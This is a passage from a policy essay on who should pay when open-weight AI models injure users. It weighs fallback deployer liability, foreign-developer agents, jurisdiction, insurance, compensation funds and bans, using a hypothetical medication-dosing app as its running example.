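The best level of platform liability can be lower than the harm that firms don't pay for. Suppose a harmful firm gains $8 from an interaction, pays $5 of that to the platform and causes $10 of harm on average. Blocking the firm makes society $2 better off, because it prevents $10 of harm and forgoes $8 of gains. But a platform liable for the full $10 would save $5 by blocking the firm, the damages minus its lost fee, so it would spend too much on audits. If it owed only $7, it would save $2, the same as the benefit to society.

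Hua and Spier assume in their main model that the platform itself can pay, that lawsuits cost nothing, and that everyone can see how much the platform audits. They also consider shops where users decide on each purchase. Platform liability is unnecessary there, and can do damage, if users can see the platform's audits and would suffer all the harm themselves, because they already pay less for risky goods. The medication app's users see neither the model nor the tests, so this exception does not apply to them.

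Hosts could do some of this checking efficiently. A platform with 1,000 customers using the same model could look for common faults once, then remove the model or charge more for it. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) counts platforms' ability to monitor with AI among the factors an economic analysis should now consider.

But a host does not know how each customer will use a model, and it could not easily check that a dosing app handles kidney disease correctly. It would also have little reason to keep an obscure developer's model that earned small fees and exposed it to a possible $2 million claim. Deployers could avoid a cautious host by downloading the weights and running them on their own machines, but then nobody would be checking the model for them.

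The main intermediaries are becoming better able to pay damages. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August and that Nvidia bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion in September. Injured users would have more reason to sue these intermediaries, and the new owners would have more reason to limit which models the platforms offer.

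### Large suppliers

Some of the business that foreign open-weight models lost would go to a few American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already receive 69% of what businesses spend on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures. Together they receive 95% of spending on direct access to models.

If the businesses in the survey replaced all their open models with closed ones at average prices, their total model bill would rise by about 18%. In practice, many would use AI less or keep the open models for tasks that cannot injure anyone. For example, a company that uses Kimi to sort its own invoices faces little risk of liability under a rule about injuries.

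Testing also favours large deployers. A $20,000 programme costs $10 per user for an app with 2,000 users, but two cents per user for an app with a million. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 18% said difficulty evaluating or comparing models was one of their main problems with open models. Larger companies can hire people to do this work.

Without a fallback rule, however, competition is already uneven, because only developers that can be sued have to include the cost of future claims in their prices. This may explain part of the $70,000 gap in the example. Fallback liability would remove this advantage for developers that cannot be sued, but would leave any advantage from cheaper training or better engineering.

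### American developers who publish weights

Under the AI LEAD Act, deployers would like a model that an American developer gives away, because it costs them nothing and the developer can be sued and can pay damages. But the developer would be liable for defects in every copy and earn nothing from most of them.

Suppose 1,000 companies run such a model in risky applications, and each company has a 2% chance per year of a $2 million injury caused by a defect in the model. The developer would face an average of 20 claims and $40 million in damages a year. It could not raise the price to cover this, because the model is free.

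Amazon might accept that cost if Ergo brought customers to its cloud business, but a university or small non-profit could not afford it. A smaller developer like this could stop publishing weights, or it could forbid medical use in its licence, which might make a company that ignored the restriction liable for misuse. It could also release the model through a company with almost no assets. The first large claim would make that company insolvent and could leave deployers paying in its place.

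The rule could therefore reduce the supply of American open-weight models just as deployers wanted more of them. The size of this effect would depend on whether courts would hold a developer strictly liable for a free model.

### Should a free release be treated differently?

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that developers of open models should not get immunity just because they gave the public something valuable. Choi compares such immunity to the old rule that protected charities from lawsuits, which courts and scholars have largely rejected. On this view, a laboratory that gives away a model should take due care, just as a hospital must when it treats patients for free.

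In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for developers in general, arguing that negligence takes better account of benefits to other people. This matters especially for free weights, because under strict liability the laboratory would pay for the injuries but collect little of the value its model creates for others. Under negligence, a court could weigh that value when deciding whether the laboratory should have released the model or tested it further.

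These arguments are compatible, since Choi's comparison with charities supports a duty of care but not necessarily strict liability. Neither helps an injured person collect from a laboratory that a court cannot reach. But they affect the deployer's liability, because a deployer that stands in for the developer owes only what the developer would have owed. If courts held the laboratory liable only for negligence, the medication company would pay when the laboratory had been careless, but not for a defect that careful training would have missed.

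Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Deployers could react the same way. A test report that records 40 wrong doses would help the user prove that the model was defective, so the company might test less or write less down.

### Open models and competition

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights after news that American officials had considered limits on Chinese models. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he argues that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy could protect them from competition without making anyone safer. Businesses would then depend on a handful of suppliers whose systems they cannot inspect.

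Fallback liability is milder than a ban, which Mozilla says Washington debated and decided against. The cost it adds rises with the model's danger, so a company could keep using a safe foreign model and still keep most of the savings. In the example, a foreign model with a 1% chance of injury costs $50,000 a year in total, half the price of the domestic one.

That reply is less convincing when nobody knows the risk. A company that cannot tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance may choose a well-known American developer to be safe, and its lawyers or insurer may insist on it. A careful but little-known foreign developer would then lose customers along with careless ones. Shared evaluations would reduce this problem.

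### Placing responsibility on whoever controls the use

Buytaert proposes giving each party duties that match what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, and repositories for showing where a model came from and whether its files are intact. Companies that build products would be responsible for what the model can access and when a person must approve its actions, and users for deliberate misuse.

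On this approach, the medication company should pay if it sent doses straight to patients without a maximum-dose filter, because it controlled that decision. It should not pay for a hidden fault from the laboratory's training. Buytaert compares AI to driving, where a bar in many American states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar is liable because it ignored the customer's visible drunkenness, not because the driver has no money.

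Supporters of fallback liability can reply that the company also controlled which model it used. It could have paid more for one whose developer would compensate an injured user, and it kept the money it saved by not doing so. This is a good reply if the company had a real alternative, such as the domestic model in the example, and knew or could have found out that the laboratory could not be sued. But if every suitable model came from a developer that could not be sued, the company's only other choice was not to offer the app, and the reply is weak.

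## Other ways to close the gap

Fallback liability leaves the developer out of reach and makes somebody else pay. Legislators could instead make the developer easier to sue, set money aside for victims, restrict which models companies use, or make the deployer pay first in every case. The table compares these options:

| Option | Does the injured user get paid? | Does the developer gain a reason to be careful? | Does it work for weights already downloaded or published anonymously? |
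|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent for foreign developers | Only if the developer has assets within reach | Yes, if it registers and has something to lose | Hardly |
| Deposit from the developer | Yes, until the deposit runs out | Yes, up to the size of the deposit | No |
| Compulsory insurance for deployers | Yes, if insurers sell the cover | Very little | Yes |
| Compensation fund | Yes | Only if the fund can recover money from it | Yes |
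| Identity checks by repositories | No, but the user learns whom to sue | A little | Only for models still on the site |
| Ban on certain models | No, but the ban may prevent the injury | Yes, if it wants customers in that country | Only if the ban covers use as well as downloads |
| Deployer always pays first | Yes, up to the deployer's assets and insurance | Only through contracts | Yes |

### A local agent who can receive a lawsuit

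In Senate testimony about foreign manufacturers, Gowen (2009) listed four obstacles for injured Americans: identifying the manufacturer, serving process, establishing jurisdiction and collecting a judgment. A duty to appoint a local agent mainly deals with serving process.

Title IV of the AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to appoint an American agent before making a system available in the United States. The developer would send the agent's name, address and written acceptance to the Attorney General, who would publish a registry. The user in the dosing example could then look up the Chinese laboratory's agent and serve the lawsuit within days, without going through the ministry in Beijing.

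The U.S. Senate text does not define "foreign developer", so it is unclear whether the duty covers an American who uploads models from Berlin. It also requires the agent to be a "permanent resident of the United States", which, read literally, might exclude the companies that serve as agents professionally.

The sanction is also weak. A foreign developer without an agent "may not deploy" a system in the United States, and the Attorney General can seek an injunction to stop it. But the bill defines a deployer as someone who uses or operates a system. A laboratory that only posts weights arguably does neither, so it could ignore the duty to register without breaking the ban. The court would also need jurisdiction over the laboratory to issue an injunction, and the ban does not apply to the American company that downloaded the weights.

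### Why an agent does not settle jurisdiction

If a developer appoints an agent to accept legal papers, the user can serve a lawsuit on that agent, but the court still needs jurisdiction over the developer. The appointment gives the court jurisdiction only if the law treats it as consent to be sued there.

The leading case is *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023). Robert Mallory had worked for the railway in Ohio and Virginia and blamed chemicals at work for his cancer. He sued in Pennsylvania, where the company was neither incorporated nor based. But it had registered to do business there, and a Pennsylvania statute let the state's courts hear any claim against a registered company. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this did not violate due process. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Jackson wrote that a company can waive its right to object to jurisdiction, and that Norfolk Southern had done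 so by registering.

Under California's law, claimants can serve an out-of-state company through its agent, but the state's courts have held that appointing an agent does not expose the company to unrelated claims, according to Tucker Ellis' *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Pennsylvania Corporate Registration Statute* (2023). Like California's law, Title IV has no consent clause.

Congress could pass a consent-to-jurisdiction law with less constitutional risk than a state could. Justice Alito, whose vote was needed for the majority in *Mallory*, suspected that Pennsylvania's law breached the limits on how far states may burden interstate commerce. Those limits do not bind Congress, and in *Fuld* the Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that treated certain conduct as consent to jurisdiction.

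Registration might help the user even without a consent clause. The judge in the MiniMax case accepted a trademark application as sufficient contact with the United States at that stage, and registering a product for the American market looks like at least as strong a contact.

But registering an agent does not bring any money into the country, and it could even leave the user worse off. If registration brought a rich laboratory into court while the laboratory's assets stayed in China, the medication company could leave the case under section 302(b), and the user might never be paid.

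### The earlier bill on foreign manufacturers

Durbin had already introduced a bill with a consent clause, the Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability Act, with Senators Whitehouse and Sessions in 2009. *In Pursuit of Parity*, an article from the American law firm Kreindler, describes the bill. Neither that bill nor its successors became law.

The House version, the *Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability Act of 2013*, covered drugs, medical devices, consumer products, chemicals and pesticides. A foreign manufacturer would have had to appoint an agent in a state with a substantial connection to the product's import or sale. By registering, it would have consented to lawsuits about the product in that state's courts. Agencies would have exempted manufacturers below a minimum size.

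Importers would also have had to declare to customs that they had checked the registry and that, as far as they knew, the manufacturer had an agent. Importers could have been penalized for false declarations, which would have made the duty enforceable even when authorities could not penalize the manufacturer.

Congress could adapt that idea by requiring commercial deployers to check the registry before they use a model. The rule could cover copies they already have, and it would keep a pseudonymous uploader's weights out of commercial products. The rule would need a size threshold, which Title IV lacks. As written, Title IV requires a student in Nairobi who posts a small model to have an American agent, as it does Moonshot AI.

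The libertarian Cato Institute's *Consumer Safety Bill Could Boomerang against US Manufacturers* warned that the manufacturers bill might be more about restricting trade than protecting the public. An AI registry would raise the same suspicion if most of the developers it shut out were Chinese.

### Representatives in Europe and South Korea

The EU's AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation and deals with regulators. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and architecture, are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of the largest open-weight models may therefore need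 a representative, but independent uploaders of small and modified models usually do not.

A European representative can help a victim more than an American agent can, because the EU's product liability directive makes a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative itself liable. The EU defines "authorised representative" broadly enough that one appointed under the AI Act may count, though no court has decided this. A representative facing that risk would sensibly demand money or a guarantee from the developer before accepting the role.

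South Korea limits its rule to large companies. According to the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, a foreign AI business may need a domestic representative if it meets any of these thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
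- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

A company that the ministry has fined for disobeying an order to correct or stop a violation may also need a representative. Chambers explains that the foreign company is responsible for its representative's violations as if they were its own. But the representative deals with the regulator and does not guarantee payment to injured users.

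A small laboratory whose free weights run inside hundreds of Korean apps could fall below all three thresholds, because the apps' users and revenue belong to other companies. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that Korea should drop the revenue and user thresholds and base oversight on the system's risk. This approach would work better for the dosing app, but regulators would still have to find the laboratory.

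### Deposits and compulsory insurance

Requiring a deposit would address the problem of collecting a judgment. The National Consumers League's *NCL supporting Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability Act* (2010) describes an earlier version of the manufacturers bill as requiring an insurance bond as well as an agent, but the 2013 text does not require a bond.

Suppose the Chinese laboratory had to post a $10 million bond. The bond would cover five injuries like the one in the dosing example. In the earlier example of 1,000 risky apps running one model, injuries cost $40 million a year, so the bond would last about three months. The laboratory would also have little reason to post it. Customs can stop a container of drywall until the manufacturer provides security, but nobody stops a download of model weights. If the laboratory earns nothing from its weights, it would lose no revenue by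 refusing.

Compulsory insurance for deployers is easier to enforce, and it could correct the incentives of companies with little to lose. In the earlier calculation, a company with $500,000 in assets kept using the foreign model without testing it, because it would never pay more than a quarter of the loss. If it had to insure the full $2 million at a price equal to the expected loss, its costs would change:

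| Choice at a 5% chance of injury | Yearly cost without insurance | Yearly cost with full insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic model | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Foreign model, untested | $55,000 | $130,000 |
| Foreign model, tested | $60,000 | $90,000 |

Mandatory insurance would lead a small company to test the model as a richer one would, but only if the insurer can verify the tests and charge less to companies that run them. It also depends on insurers selling the cover, and many are moving to exclude generative AI. If no insurer sold it, the requirement would amount to a ban on the company's app.

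### Compensation funds

Article 8(5) of the European directive allows, but does not require, each country to pay victims from a compensation scheme, "preferably not funded by public revenue". A scheme can cover cases where nobody can be held liable under the directive, or where the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist. The wording does not seem to cover a solvent Chinese laboratory that loses in court and refuses to pay.

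European countries already have similar funds, usually paid for by motor insurers, for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A pseudonymous uploader is a bit like a hit-and-run driver, so a fund suits that version of the dosing example particularly well. The user would not have to find the uploader or depend on the medication company being able to pay.

A fund that paid every claim from the 1,000 risky apps above would need $40,000 a year from each company. If they all paid the same amount, a company that reduced its risk by testing would save nothing. The fund could charge more for riskier uses or give discounts for testing, but it would then need much of an insurer's expertise.

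A fund would be better able than one injured user to pursue the developer. With 20 claims against the same laboratory, it could justify suing for $40 million in China, whereas a user with $2 million at stake may not find a lawyer.

### Duties for repositories and hosts

Model repositories could help injured people identify developers. Since 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required American online marketplaces to verify the identities of high-volume sellers. A similar rule could require Hugging Face to verify the identity of anyone whose models pass a certain number of downloads, and to disclose their name to an injured person. Without the threshold, the rule would cover millions of models, most of which nobody uses in a risky product.

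Repositories could also record who downloads a model and warn them if someone finds a dangerous fault, which would be the nearest thing to a recall. But the warning would reach only those who downloaded the model directly from the repository. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points out that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

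Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants repositories and cloud companies to enforce safety reviews. The Trump administration's voluntary review programme reportedly exempts open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the programme should cover them and that the government should ban models that fail. MacCarthy considers a ban on all open models a terrible idea.

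The usual objection is that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, and that an American ban can reach both. His reply is persuasive for the medication company, which would not risk its business on an illegal download, but weaker for a criminal with a copy on a hard drive.

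But these reviews are about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model could pass and still confuse milligrams with micrograms.

### Bans and disclosure

The U.S. government has so far not imposed a general ban on Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, reports that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings instead. It also reports that the Commerce Department had examined adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, and that this would effectively block American access to their technology. Listing seems unlikely to block access to open weights, because it mainly restricts exports to the listed companies. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, is already on the list, and its weights can still be downloaded.

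*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not listed any developer over claims that Chinese laboratories copied American models' capabilities. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill advancing in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

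The administration has also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The plan would cover Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials want to discourage such use without imposing new restrictions, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would also let an injured user learn which model an app uses without first suing the deployer.

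A ban works much better on a hosted model than on published weights, because nobody can switch off copies on other people's machines. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

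A ban also does not compensate anyone. If the medication company used a banned model, the user could argue that breaking the law was itself negligent, but courts generally accept that argument only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A ban adopted for national security is not meant to prevent injuries from wrong doses.

### Making the deployer pay first in every case

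The last option is to make the deployer compensate the victim whether or not anyone can sue the developer. Vietnam has a rule like this for high-risk systems, in a law that took effect on 1 March 2026.

If a high-risk AI system causes damage even though the deployer managed and used it according to the rules, Article 29(2) requires the deployer to compensate the victim. The deployer can then ask the provider, the developer or others for reimbursement. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a government translation, makes reimbursement "subject to any agreement between the parties". LuatVietnam, a legal database, translates the condition as "if there is an agreement", and the legal publisher Conventus Law also reads the law as requiring one. If an agreement is required, a company that downloaded free weights under a licence disclaiming all liability would have no right to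 reimbursement under this article.

The deployer is not liable if the victim's intentional fault caused all the damage, or in cases of force majeure or emergency. If a hacker interferes with the system, the hacker is liable, and the deployer shares that liability only if it was at fault for letting the hacker in.

This is simpler than section 302 because the user would not have to show that the laboratory is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The article also does not mention a defect, so proving that the system caused the injury may be enough. The article excludes people who use AI for personal, non-commercial purposes, which would protect the man helping his sick neighbour. But it covers businesses that only use a model, so a clinic that relied on the medication company's app could have to pay first.

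The victim's compensation still depends on whether the deployer can pay, because VGP's text of the Vietnamese law encourages deployers to buy insurance but does not require it. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam, and some need a commercial presence or a representative, but the law does not require the contact point or representative to pay damages.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal on an internet forum, goes further and would treat whatever an AI system does as the deployer's own act, including under criminal law. Google would therefore be liable for what Kimi did if it ran Kimi on its own hardware. One commenter supported liability without fault because a negligence rule can discourage companies from looking for evidence of danger. Others objected that deployers could use shell companies to avoid liability, and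 that a deployer, like the owner of a dog that bites someone, should pay for the harm but not be punished as if they had done it themselves.

Requiring the deployer to pay first in every case can also let a solvent developer avoid paying for its own defect. Under a rule like Vietnam's, the developer pays only if the deployer has a contract or another legal claim against it, and a 40-person company may have neither. Under section 302, a solvent American developer generally pays for its own defect.

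Healthcare AI systems already operating in Vietnam when the law took effect have until September 2027 to comply, so evidence of how deployers respond will take time to emerge.
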